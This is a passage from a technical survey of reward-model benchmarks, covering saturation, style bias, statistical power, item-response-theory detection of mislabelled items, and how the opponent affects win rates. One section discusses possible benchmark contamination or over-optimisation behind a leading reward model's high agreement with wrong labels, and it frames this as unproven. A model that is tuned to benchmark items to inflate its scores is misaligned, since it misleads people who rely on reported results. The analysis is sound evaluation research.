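| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B (experimental) | 97.8 | 96.0 | 86.5 |

InternLM2 and ArmoRM are 0.2 points apart on RewardBench, but ArmoRM leads by 10.2 points on RewardBench 2 and InternLM2 leads by 2.9 on RM-Bench. INF-ORM and LDL-Reward are almost tied on RewardBench but 4 points apart on both RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. Across 31 open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that a rise on RewardBench from about 80 to above 90 could come with a better, worse or unchanged average on seven newer benchmarks.

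The table also helps explain the roughly 20-point drop from RewardBench to RewardBench 2. If INF-ORM's errors were independent, its 95.1% on pairs would become 86.0% when it had to pick the one right answer from four. It scored 76.5%, so the format could account for about half of its 18.6-point drop and the harder material for the rest.

RewardBench illustrates the difference between stagnation and saturation. Before the new Skywork models, the top five scores listed by Liu, Zeng and colleagues ranged from 93.9 to 95.1. Treating the benchmark as 3,000 equally weighted pairs, with α at 0.5, gives a saturation index of 0.93. With the new models included, the top five ranged from 94.3 to 97.8 and the index fell to 0.41, so by this measure RewardBench became less saturated as scores approached 100%. The earlier scores were probably close together more because of the models than because of the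 benchmark, since 16 of the 20 leading models shared a base model or had very similar training data. There is little room for scores to spread out again, because the leader is 2.2 points from a perfect score and label errors may put the real ceiling lower.

RM-Bench approached saturation even faster, with the best average rising from 70.1 in October 2024 to 96.0 in July 2025. RewardBench 2 has more room left, and progress has been slower. In June 2026, *Skill-RM* (2026) reported 85.0 for its method, in which a language model judges answers using reusable evaluation instructions. That is above the standard Skywork model from the year before but below the experimental one, which scored 86.5. The records of 97.8 on RewardBench, 96.0 on RM-Bench and 86.5 on RewardBench 2 are lower bounds for late 2026, because much stronger language models have come out since.

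Researchers still use the older tests. In November 2026, *RightDiff* (2026) evaluated a new reward model on RewardBench and RM-Bench. Other papers modify RewardBench 2. *EnGRICH* (2026) leaves out the domain with several right answers and splits each of the remaining 1,763 prompts into three pairs, so random guessing again scores 50%. *RM-OPD* (2026) also splits the prompts into pairs and reports only the maths and safety domains. Neither paper's scores are comparable with official RewardBench 2 scores, even though they are reported under the same name.

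### A gain that comes only from easy items

Even when a benchmark separates two models, the difference may come from the wrong items. RM-Bench makes this visible by reporting results at three levels of difficulty, which use the same questions and differ only in how the answers are presented.

Liu, Yao and colleagues prepared each correct and each incorrect answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect version gives nine comparisons for each of the 1,327 prompts. Three are easy because the correct answer has the more elaborate style, three are normal because the styles match, and three are hard because the incorrect answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored the content and always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones,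 so a high score on the easy comparisons can be a sign of bias as well as skill.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reproduce the following results from Liu, Zeng and colleagues.

| Reward model | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 64.7 | 70.5 | 74.2 | 49.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
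| InternLM2-20B | 72.1 | 79.4 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 72.2 | 92.2 | 76.5 | 47.8 |

The larger Skywork model scores 2.9 points higher than the smaller one on average, but 2.3 points lower on the normal items and 7.2 points lower on the hard ones. The whole gain comes from an 18.4-point lead on the easy items, where a preference for long, formatted answers helps. Someone who chose between them by average score would probably get the model with the stronger style bias.

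However, the smaller model's easy score of 70.5 looks suspiciously low. An earlier version scored 89.0 on the easy items when Liu, Yao and colleagues tested it. Wang and colleagues trained their own model from the same Llama base on the same preference data, and it scored 86.2. With that score, the smaller Skywork model would average 69.9 and overtake the larger one. The example shows how the average works, but it isn't strong evidence about these two models.

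The comparison between the reward models InternLM2 and Nemotron doesn't depend on an unusual score. Their averages differ by only 0.1 points, but InternLM2 scores 15 points higher on the hard items and Nemotron scores 12.8 points higher on the easy ones, so the average hides how different they are.

An average can also hide the effect of a training method. Wang and colleagues wanted to make a reward model less sensitive to style. They estimated how each of about 74,500 training pairs affected the model's performance on the three kinds of items, gave more weight to pairs that would help on hard items and less to those that helped on easy ones, and retrained the model. Over five training runs, accuracy rose by an average of 14.2 points on the hard items and fell by 14.0 on the easy items, but the overall score fell by only 0.4 points.

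Some of the loss on easy items was harmful. On safe questions that sound dangerous, the right response is a full answer and the wrong one is a refusal, which is usually much shorter. Accuracy on these questions fell by 44.1 points for easy items and by 16.8 points for normal items, where the two responses match in style. Wang and colleagues traced most of this loss to about 2,100 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. When they restored the original weight of those pairs, the loss on easy items shrank to 13.3 points and the improvement on hard items remained.

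RM-Bench can reveal all this because its designers controlled the style of every answer. Most benchmarks have no style labels, so finding out which items separate models requires analyzing the individual results.

### Whether a benchmark can detect the reported gain

The saturation index compares first place with fifth, but papers on new methods usually claim smaller differences. *Skill-RM* leads the standard Skywork model by 0.9 points on RewardBench 2. At this score level, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.5 points if their errors are independent, so the lead is 0.6 standard errors. RewardBench 2 can separate the first model from the fifth and still be too imprecise to confirm this gain.

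Shah tested for this directly with the 47 planning tasks. For each language model, Shah compared a structured description of the user with five alternatives: no description, retrieved past decisions, a single merged profile, the structured description without its rule for conflicts, and the structured description with worked examples. For each comparison, Shah calculated the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that the test would find 80% of the time. A larger difference counts as resolved.

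The benchmark resolved all five comparisons for Llama 3.3 70B, three for GPT-4o and two for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The thresholds fell as the models got stronger, but the differences fell faster. For instance, the structured description beat the merged profile by 10.5 points with Llama, above the threshold of 8.0. Its lead was 6.4 points with GPT-4o, below the threshold of 6.9, and 3.0 points with Claude, below the threshold of 5.8.

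Claude got 35 perfect scores with the structured description, 34 with worked examples added, and 32 with the merged profile. These high counts left little room for the three formats to produce different results, which largely explains why neither comparison among them showed a clear difference. The test set-up may also have contributed, since Shah ran Claude once per task and the other models five times.

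There may be a real effect even when a comparison is unresolved. An earlier version of Shah's study reported that worked examples helped in general, but that conclusion no longer held after Shah corrected errors in the evaluation software. GPT-4o still gained 2.8 points, which was below the 4.7-point threshold. Shah estimates that detecting a 2.8-point gain would take about 130 tasks, nearly three times as many as the benchmark has.

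## Using item response theory to find informative and mislabelled items

Some benchmark items can't separate models, and others have wrong labels, so models that judge those items correctly lose points. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, can help find both. It uses a table of which test takers got which questions right to estimate each test taker's ability and each question's properties together. On a reward model benchmark, the test takers are models, and getting an item right means agreeing with its label.

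### Ability, difficulty, discrimination, floor and ceiling

The simplest version, the Rasch model, has one number for each model, its ability θ, and one for each item, its difficulty b:

P(correct) = σ(θ − b)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the item as the opponent, so a model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when the item's difficulty equals the model's ability.

Anyone who ranks models by average score is implicitly relying on the Rasch model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) proves that items must follow the Rasch formula if results on different items are independent at any given ability and the total number of correct answers holds all the information about a model's ability. Two models with the same total then get the same ability estimate whichever items they solved, so every item counts equally.

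Real items differ in how much they reveal. A second item parameter, the discrimination a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises around the item's difficulty:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

On an item with low discrimination, strong models do only slightly better than weak ones. A third parameter, the guessing floor c, is the chance of success for a model with no ability at all, such as 50% on a pair of answers. The fourth is the ceiling d, the chance of success for a model of unlimited ability. Barton and Lord added it in 1981 to allow for careless mistakes by strong students. The full formula is:

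P(correct) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

The table shows how each parameter changes the chance of success on an item of difficulty 0.

| Item | Ability −2 | Ability 0 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only (a = 1) | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Discrimination raised to 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Guessing floor of 50% added | 51% | 75% | 99% |
| Ceiling lowered to 90% | 51% | 70% | 89% |

As with Bradley-Terry strengths, adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predicted probabilities. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale, usually by setting the mean of the models' abilities to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

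### How much information an item carries

Fisher information measures how precisely the result on an item pins down a model's ability. When the formula has only difficulty and discrimination, it is:

I = a² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's chance of getting the item right, and p(1 − p) is the same factor that determines how far a change in strength moves a win rate. The information peaks at a²/4 when ability equals difficulty, and it is close to zero when the model is almost certain to get the item right or almost certain to get it wrong. Information from independent items adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 / √(total information).

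If all items have discrimination 1, a model with ability 2 has a 98.2% chance of success on an item of difficulty −2, so the item provides 0.018 units of information about the model's ability. An item of difficulty 2, which matches the model's ability, provides 0.25 units. A thousand of the easy items provide 17.7 units, as much as about 71 matched items, and either set gives an ability estimate with a standard error of about 0.24. A thousand matched items would reduce the standard error to 0.06.

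High discrimination makes an item more informative only for models whose ability is near the item's difficulty. When discrimination doubles from 1 to 2, the information from the item matched to the model's ability rises from 0.25 to 1, but the information from the easy item falls from 0.018 to 0.001.

The best items for one model can therefore be useless for another. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark items from the results of 102 language models. They then simulated a training run on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of commonsense reasoning, with ability rising steadily over 50 checkpoints. The most informative items were very easy ones at the start and very hard ones at the end. Adaptive tests use this by picking items to suit each model.

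Guessing also costs information. For a curve of any shape:

I = (dP/dθ)² / (P(1 − P))

When discrimination is 1 and ability equals difficulty, an item's information is 0.25 without guessing, 0.15 if a guess succeeds a quarter of the time, and 0.083 if it succeeds half the time. So a RewardBench 2 item with four answers provides 1.8 times as much information as a RewardBench pair equally well matched to ability, before accounting for any difference in difficulty.

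### Items that separate no models

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied the four-parameter model to RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs for difficult questions. They added three factual multiple-choice tests: GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and versions of the mathematics benchmarks MATH and GSM8K, for a total of 20,986 items. Their 114 models date from 2023 to 2026. Six are reward models, and the rest are generative language models ranging from 0.8 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems. To avoid near-duplicates, they left out models until no two had patterns of right and wrong answers that correlated at 0.8 or more.

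Before fitting any model, Land and Bikel dropped 1,822 items. Every generative model gave the same answer on 1,685 of these, and on the other 137 the most common answer was invalid or tied with another. The share dropped varied widely by benchmark, from 526 of 2,652 items (20%) in RewardBench and 1,222 of 10,324 (12%) in RM-Bench to only 12 of 1,385 (1%) in RewardBench 2. Safety questions were the least useful. They dropped 185 of 583 in RewardBench and 359 of 1,050 in RM-Bench's easy safety subset, but none of the 380 factuality items in RewardBench 2.

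A fifth of RewardBench's items can't separate even generative models that differ enormously in ability, and more items would fail to separate models in a comparison limited to strong ones. But the filter for unanimous answers didn't include the six reward models, so some of the dropped items may still separate reward models, which RewardBench is meant to evaluate.

When every model gives the same answer, the item may be mislabelled rather than easy. On 27 items, every generative model rejected the answer labelled as better. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 of the labels wrong and 5 a matter of taste. For one RM-Bench prompt about how to make escargot, the answer labelled as better is a one-sentence summary, while the answer labelled as worse is a full recipe with measurements, an oven temperature and a baking time.

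### Comparing a ceiling of 1 with a ceiling of 0

Estimating four parameters for every item at once would require fitting about 80,000 numbers, and the search could easily settle on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore worked in two stages. They first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which models that did well on the rest of the subset also tended to do well (a correlation above 0.2). Here they set the floor to the guessing rate and the ceiling to 1, and estimated one discrimination per subset. They then held the abilities fixed and estimated all four parameters separately for each of the 19,164 remaining items.

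If an item's label is right, the chance that a model agrees with it rises towards a ceiling of 100% as models get stronger, however hard the item is. A wrong label lowers the ceiling because the strongest models disagree with it. Mislabelled items should therefore have low estimated ceilings, but the estimates bunch at the ends of the scale. With 12,357 above 0.999 and 151 below 0.001, the items within either group can't be ranked. The search for the best fit can also miss it, and one mislabelled RewardBench 2 item had an estimated ceiling of 0.73.

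So Land and Bikel fitted each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0. With d at 0, the formula becomes:

P(agrees with label) = c × (1 − σ(a(θ − b)))

This curve falls as ability rises. Their indicator is the difference in how well the two curves fit:

Δℓ = ℓ(ceiling 0) − ℓ(ceiling 1)

Here ℓ is the average log-likelihood, the mean logarithm of the probability the fitted curve gives to each model's actual result. A positive Δℓ means the falling curve fits better, so the label is probably wrong.

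Suppose ten weak models share one ability and ten strong models share a higher one. Six weak models agree with the label, but only one strong model does. The falling curve can match both rates, 60% and 10%, which gives an ℓ of −0.50. A curve with a ceiling of 1 can't fall, so its best fit is a flat line at the overall rate of 35%, with an ℓ of −0.65. Δℓ is then 0.15. If one weak model and six strong ones had agreed with the label, Δℓ would be −0.15, and the item would look hard but correctly labelled.

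### How reliably the test finds wrong labels

The test flagged 874 items, or 4.6% of those fitted. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 read each item along with up to three models' arguments for the label and up to three for the main alternative. The model then classed each label as correct, wrong or subjective. Excluding subjective cases, 95% of the 200 highest-ranked items had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had wrong or subjective labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

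There are so many unflagged items that this 3% amounts to roughly 550 doubtful labels, compared with about 710 among the flagged items, so the test missed around 45% of the doubtful labels. It is much more useful for producing a short list of errors than for confirming that a benchmark is free of them.

Much of its power comes from counting how many strong models reject an item's label. When Land and Bikel ranked items only by how many of the ten strongest models did so, 91.5% of the top 200 were mislabelled. Hofmann and colleagues had found that many items with low discrimination are mislabelled, but when Land and Bikel ranked items by low discrimination in the two-parameter model, the figure was only 72.5%. Someone with results from ten strong models can therefore find most of the worst errors without fitting an item response model.

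### Where wrong labels come from

The share of flagged items varies widely. The percentages below leave out items that Land and Bikel dropped before fitting.

| Subset | Flagged items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat, hard | 112 | 32% |
| RM-Bench, chat, easy | 43 | 15% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 23 | 21% |
| RewardBench 2, factuality | 37 | 10% |
| RewardBench, chat | 26 | 13% |
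| RewardBench, reasoning | 4 | under 1% |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 14 | 14% |
| MATH, all five levels | 21 | under 1% |

RewardBench 2 has a higher share of flagged items (10%) than RM-Bench (7%) or RewardBench (4%), but that doesn't prove its labels are worse. Land and Bikel read all 522 items with a Δℓ above 0.05 outside GPQA. Only about half of the RewardBench 2 factuality items they read had wrong labels. The rest were matters of taste or items where the models favoured a smoother answer over the correct one.

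The most common cause of wrong labels was a mechanical rule for choosing the better answer. RM-Bench pairs short correct answers with long flawed ones, and some of the short answers are too short to be useful. One prompt asks for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays. The answer labelled as better restates the task in one sentence without giving any code, while the answer labelled as worse contains a working program. In RewardBench's chat subset, the answer labelled as better usually came from a model with a higher AlpacaEval win rate. When a prompt asked for a first-person description of reaching the summit of Everest, the model with the higher win rate began by explaining that it was an AI without emotions. The weaker model wrote the description in character, but its answer was labelled "rejected".

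Automatic checks also miss errors. One RM-Bench item requires a JavaScript function that returns two counts. The code labelled as correct passed its tests but returns only the second count, because JavaScript evaluates `(evenCount, oddCount)` to its last value.

Other errors came from older benchmarks. In one GSM8K problem, Marin and Nancy each eat 4 apples a day, and the question is how many they eat in 30 days. The answer key has 150 instead of 240, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. A JudgeBench item about a hawk dropping its prey comes from a calculus problem whose answer is 209.1 metres. In MMLU-Pro, another benchmark, the problem became a multiple-choice question with 198.7 as the official answer. The JudgeBench pair based on that version labels 198.7 correct and 202.7 incorrect, but both are wrong.

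Some items have no single best answer. Land and Bikel found that all 16 of the MATH items they read had two options that stated the same mathematics in different notation. One RewardBench item asks for an environmental slogan, and its two candidate answers differ only in style.

If a third of the labels on RM-Bench's hard chat items are doubtful, some of the reward models' apparent bias towards long, formatted answers on these items is a correct preference for the better answer. One bad answer can spoil several pairs, so the 112 flagged items reflect fewer than 112 separate mistakes. Flagged items are less common in the other domains, and they make up 8% of RM-Bench's hard items across all four.

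### How label errors lower the ceiling

If a share w of the labels is wrong, a model's score depends on its accuracy q on the correctly labelled items and on how often it agrees with the wrong labels, g:

score = (1 − w) × q + w × g

A faultless model matches every correct label (q = 100%) and no wrong ones (g = 0%), so it scores 95% on a test with 5% wrong labels. Any model that scores higher must be matching some of the wrong labels.

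Wrong labels can change the order of models well below the ceiling. Suppose model A is right on 98% of the correctly labelled items and agrees with 10% of the wrong labels, while model B is right on 96% and agrees with 78%. If 5% of the labels are wrong, A scores 93.6% and B scores 95.1%, so B leads by 1.5 points even though A is the better judge. Something like this has happened on GSM8K, where Truong and colleagues report that about 5% of the questions are invalid. After a revision, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest place to second.

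Land and Bikel's reading of flagged items allows a rough estimate of RewardBench's ceiling. Items with Δℓ above 0.05 make up 15 of 280 in chat, 29 of 443 in hard chat, 8 of 583 in safety and 2 of 1,346 in reasoning. A model that disagreed with all of these labels and got everything else right would score 96.6% if the four groups counted equally. The experimental Skywork model scored 97.8%. The true ceiling could be somewhat higher, because some labels are a matter of taste, or lower, because the test misses errors. Either way, gains in the last few points of RewardBench are poor evidence of better judgment.

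### A leading reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Land and Bikel found that the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which had the highest score in the RewardBench 2 paper, agreed with flagged labels on preference benchmarks 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. A better reward model should agree with wrong labels less often. The other reward models stayed within the range of the generative models, and no reward model stood out on the factual multiple-choice tests.

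The extra agreement adds little to the score directly. In RewardBench 2, 63 of the 1,385 items had a Δℓ above 0.05. If Skywork's 40-point difference held on those items, it would add about 1.8 points, close to Skywork's 2-point lead over the runner-up. In RM-Bench, the same calculation gives 1.4 points, a small part of Skywork's 17-point lead over INF-ORM. The greater concern is that a model can learn wrong labels by training on the benchmark's data. It would then also do better on the correctly labelled items, and we can't tell from the flagged items by how much.

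Land and Bikel consider two explanations plausible. The first is accidental contamination, in which benchmark items or close copies get into the training data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and trained the standard model on 26 million of them, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same kinds of public data. The second explanation is over-optimisation, in which developers produce training data or select models with the public benchmarks in mind. Liu, Zeng and colleagues say they chose intermediate versions of the model by their accuracy on the team's own human-checked pairs. This is some evidence against deliberate selection, but it doesn't rule out indirect influence.

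Land and Bikel also acknowledge that a model may share a benchmark's labelling rule for innocent reasons. A reward model that has learned to ignore length and formatting would favour RM-Bench's one-sentence answers even if it had never seen them. RM-Bench supplies about three-quarters of the preference items with a Δℓ above 0.05, so this could account for much of the effect. Looking only at flagged items where the labelled answer is the longer one would test this explanation. If Skywork's agreement is just as high there, a bias against long answers can't be the reason.

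Liu, Zeng and colleagues credit their model's scores to careful data selection. In their experiments, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve on the initial model, while about 290,000 selected pairs were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that selection matters, but it doesn't explain why the model agrees with labels that strong models reject. Skywork published the training data for its previous generation of reward models but not for this one, so outsiders can't search it for benchmark items. Until they can, the 78% is a reason to discount Skywork's scores on these benchmarks, though it isn't proof of contamination.

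### Whether one ability is enough

Land and Bikel give each model a single ability across all seven benchmarks. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, suggest why this might work. Language models all learn mainly by predicting text from the internet, so one general ability may outweigh everything else.

The evidence is mixed. Hofmann and colleagues got their best results with one ability per benchmark. Results were worse with several abilities per benchmark, and also with one ability for all six benchmarks, which is closer to what Land and Bikel did. Reward models may be especially uneven across tasks. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found that an earlier 8-billion-parameter Skywork model ranked first of five on safety but fourth on ethics. Another model, Eurus,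 ranked first on moral stories and last on safety. Across 24 models, RewardBench scores correlated at 0.80 with accuracy on these social tasks, but at −0.37 with avoiding gender stereotypes.

Some of this unevenness comes from the tests, because an item's format can make a reward model appear to lack an ability it has. Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that INF-ORM's accuracy on everyday moral judgments rose from 39.4% to 99.6% when they changed only the prompt.

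Several abilities can make a good item look bad. Truong and colleagues show that the covariance between the results on two items has approximately the same sign as:

λ_jᵀ Σ λ_k

The vectors λ_j and λ_k contain the skill weights for items j and k, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the skills across models. If the skills are positively correlated and no weight is negative, models that do well on one item tend to do well on the other. If the weights have mixed signs, models that do well on one item can tend to do worse on the other, even when both labels are correct. RM-Bench is designed to create this situation, with a preference for elaborate answers helping on its easy items and hurting on its hard ones.

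Land and Bikel reply by measuring how far models' results depart from what a single ability score predicts. Reward models do better on preference benchmarks and worse on factual ones than their overall ability predicts, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability between models. Land and Bikel also hid 10% of the results and predicted them from the rest. The average prediction error (log-loss) was 0.271, compared with 0.339 when they used only each item's average. The predictions were worst in the subsets with the most flagged labels. Wrong labels would cause this, but so would a single ability score that describes performance on those subsets poorly.

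### Related models and shared mistakes

Item response theory treats test takers as independent. Human exams often have thousands of test takers, while benchmark studies have tens or hundreds of models, many with similar training data. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out that asking the same model again may reduce noise but doesn't add an independent test taker. Land and Bikel accept that their 114 models amount to fewer than 114 independent test takers.

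The number of models matters most when there are few of them. Land and Bikel repeated their analysis with fewer models, keeping the same range of ability, and checked the 100 highest-ranked items.

| Models | Wrong labels in the top 100, ceiling test | Wrong labels in the top 100, ranking by the ten strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
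| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models, the ceiling test no longer has an advantage. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because their method also became more accurate with a wider variety of models.

A large panel of models doesn't help if the strongest ones share a mistake. When weak models guess and strong ones choose the same tempting wrong answer, agreement with a correct label falls as ability rises, just as it does with a wrong label. GPQA has many tempting wrong answers, and experts checked its labels. The ceiling test flagged 6 of its 165 items, or 3.6%, not far below the 4.6% for all items. It flagged only 0.4% on MATH and GSM8K. Either GPQA contains more errors than people think, or the test raises more false alarms on very hard questions. Land and Bikel treated the six as false alarms, and say that a high Δℓ is a reason to review an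 item, not to change its label.

Hardy and colleagues drop the assumption of a logistic curve. For each pair of items, they find the non-decreasing function that best predicts results on one from results on the other, then average the strength of these relationships for each item. They put the items that fit poorly with the rest at the top of the review list. The method works with few models and many items, but it still assumes one dominant ability, and a mistake that strong models share would also distort its results.

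### Using a model to check the labels

The 95% precision figure depends on the verdicts of GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models. Removing it from the panel left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.999, so the ranking doesn't depend on GPT-5.4's answers. But its verdicts on the labels could still be wrong, since it may share the biases of the other strong models. If they all favour detailed answers, they will reject many of RM-Bench's short ones, and GPT-5.4 will tend to confirm that the labels are wrong.

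Land and Bikel read the 522 items themselves, which provides some protection. They found that GPT-5.4 detected many real errors but sometimes endorsed a label that was a matter of taste. Reasonable people could disagree about some RM-Bench items. In one, the answer labelled as better correctly calls the Indonesian dish opor ayam a curry but breaks off partway through the recipe. The other answer calls it a soup but gives a complete and more authentic recipe. Land and Bikel class the item as subjective, but someone who cares most about factual accuracy could defend the label.

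Truong and colleagues provide evidence from human experts, though mostly on factual tests. Their method flags questions whose results correlate weakly or negatively with those of other questions. People with relevant knowledge, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks. Up to 84% of the flagged questions in a benchmark had real flaws. The reviewer of GSM8K also found 16 invalid questions that an earlier manual revision had missed. These results support using models' results to find bad items, but nobody has done a comparable independent review of the preference benchmarks.

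### Checking a gain item by item

These methods need each model's result on each item, but most papers publish only totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level results should be public by default and introduces a collection of 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Land and Bikel have released their models' responses and a list of doubtful items.

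With such data, a reader can test a reported gain by checking the labels of the informative items, on which the old and new reward models got different results. Suppose a new model scores 1 percentage point higher on 1,000 items because it gains 30 and loses 20. If reviewers reject the labels of 12 gained items and 2 lost ones, 18 of each remain, so the entire gain comes from agreeing with incorrect labels.

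Reviewers should decide which labels to reject without knowing which model each decision would help. Deleting every item where a panel of strong models disagrees with the label, without review, would favour reward models whose preferences match the panel's.

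## How the opponent shapes a win rate

To compute a win rate, a judge compares a model's answer to each prompt with an opponent's answer instead of an answer key. The model passes the item if the judge prefers its answer, so the opponent's answer sets how hard the item is. The Rasch model treats an item as an opponent of strength b, and for a win rate this is literally true. Almost every prompt is easy against a much weaker opponent and hard against a much stronger one, so replacing the opponent can change the difficulty of the whole test even if the prompts stay the same.

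### The opponent as the difficulty of the test

Suppose models A and B have Bradley-Terry strengths of 0.2 and −0.2. A would beat B on 59.9% of prompts. The table shows each model's win rate against a fixed opponent.

| Opponent's strength | A's win rate | B's win rate | Gap | Prompts with different verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.0% | 45.0% | 10.0 points | 50.5% |
| −1.5 | 84.6% | 78.6% | 6.0 points | 30.2% |
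| −3 | 96.1% | 94.3% | 1.8 points | 9.2% |

A strong opponent pushes both win rates toward 0% instead of 100%. Against an opponent of strength 3, A wins on 5.7% of prompts and B on 3.9%, so the gap is again 1.8 points.

The last column assumes that the verdicts on A and B are independent. A wins where B loses with probability p_A(1 − p_B), and B wins where A loses with probability p_B(1 − p_A). Dividing one by the other gives:

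p_A(1 − p_B) / (p_B(1 − p_A)) = e^(s_A − s_B)

A wins 59.9% of the informative comparisons whichever opponent we choose, the same share as in a direct contest, because the opponent's strength cancels out. The opponent only changes how many comparisons are informative. With the weakest opponent in the table, we would need 5.5 times as many prompts as with the evenly matched one to collect the same number of informative comparisons.

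The prompts also affect a win rate, because most models answer very simple requests about equally well, which leaves the judge little basis for choosing between them. To select prompts for Arena-Hard, Li, Chiang and colleagues (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024) had a language model check each of 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena against seven criteria, such as whether it is specific, complex or requires expert knowledge. GPT-4's win rate against the weaker Llama 2 70B rose with the number of criteria a prompt met. Li and colleagues also compared 250 selected and 250 random prompts from another collection of real conversations. The selected prompts separated 86.7% of pairs of models, meaning that their confidence intervals didn't overlap, while the random prompts separated 75.6%.

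### The opponents of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard

AlpacaEval's first opponent, text-davinci-003, ranked sixth of nine models in an early list from the benchmark's maintainers. They found that 150 of the 805 prompts were enough to separate 74 of 78 pairs of models. But the leader, GPT-4, already had a win rate of 95.3%, so a better model could gain at most 4.7 points. In January 2024 the maintainers switched the opponent to GPT-4 Turbo to make the benchmark harder and to reflect the state of the art.

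After this change, scores clustered near the bottom of the scale instead of the top. The scores in the last column come from Dubois and colleagues and, for Vicuna, from Xu and colleagues.

| Model | Against text-davinci-003 | Against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 23.6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca-7B | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Vicuna's lead over Alpaca shrank from 43.9 points to 3.2 when the maintainers switched to a stronger opponent. They changed the judge at the same time, so the opponent isn't the only cause. The lead also fell in log-odds, from 1.9 to 0.8. If all prompts were equally difficult, a stronger opponent alone wouldn't explain that drop.

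Arena-Hard also began with a strong opponent. LMSYS, the research group behind Chatbot Arena, describes GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, simply as a "strong baseline model" in *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024). Three of the 36 models on the first leaderboard beat this baseline by scoring above 50%, while 32 scored below 50%, with scores ranging from 3.0% to 82.6%. That spread helped to separate models. Among 20 well-known models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, slightly more than length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (83.2%).

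Later models overtook GPT-4-0314. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, the ten best of 72 models averaged between 0.66 and 0.79 on a graded scale from 0 to 1. Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts. In NVIDIA's evaluation software, NeMo Skills, the opponent is o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Models trained with some preference methods are evenly matched with it. Wizwand's *Chatbot Evaluation on ArenaHard v2* lists results from September 2025 for Qwen3-32B, which scored 44% without further training, 47.5% after Bradley-Terry training, and 55.6% after training with a newer method.

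Papers from 2026 on preference methods still use these opponents. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* both report win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, and *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* uses o3-mini. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* includes scores against text-davinci-003.

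An old opponent such as GPT-4 Turbo can still be useful. In the first two papers, DPO versions of an 8-billion-parameter model win on 24.60% and 39.49% of prompts against it, far enough from 0% for improvements to show. Text-davinci-003 is a worse choice. One model in *Normalized Rewards* scored 94% against text-davinci-003 and 18% against GPT-4 Turbo. An improvement of 0.2 log-odds would add about 1.0 percentage points to the first score and 3.1 to the second.

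### Comparing 22 opponents on the same prompts

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much the opponent matters. They collected answers to the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0 from 22 models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Llama. Five open models then judged every pair of answers to each prompt, producing 866,250 verdicts.

For each judge, they fitted a Bradley-Terry model to all the verdicts to get a reference ranking. They then pretended that only one opponent was available, ranked the models by their results against it, and repeated this for all 22 opponents. To compare rankings they used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 when they disagree on every pair:

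τ = 1 − 2 × (share of pairs in a different order)

With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so we can convert the τ values back to pair counts. The table shows seven of the 22 opponents, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The informative share is the average over all pairs of models.

| Opponent | Informative share | τ with the reference ranking | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 45.5% | 0.818 | 21 |
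| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.9% | 0.827 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.5% | 0.861 | 16 |
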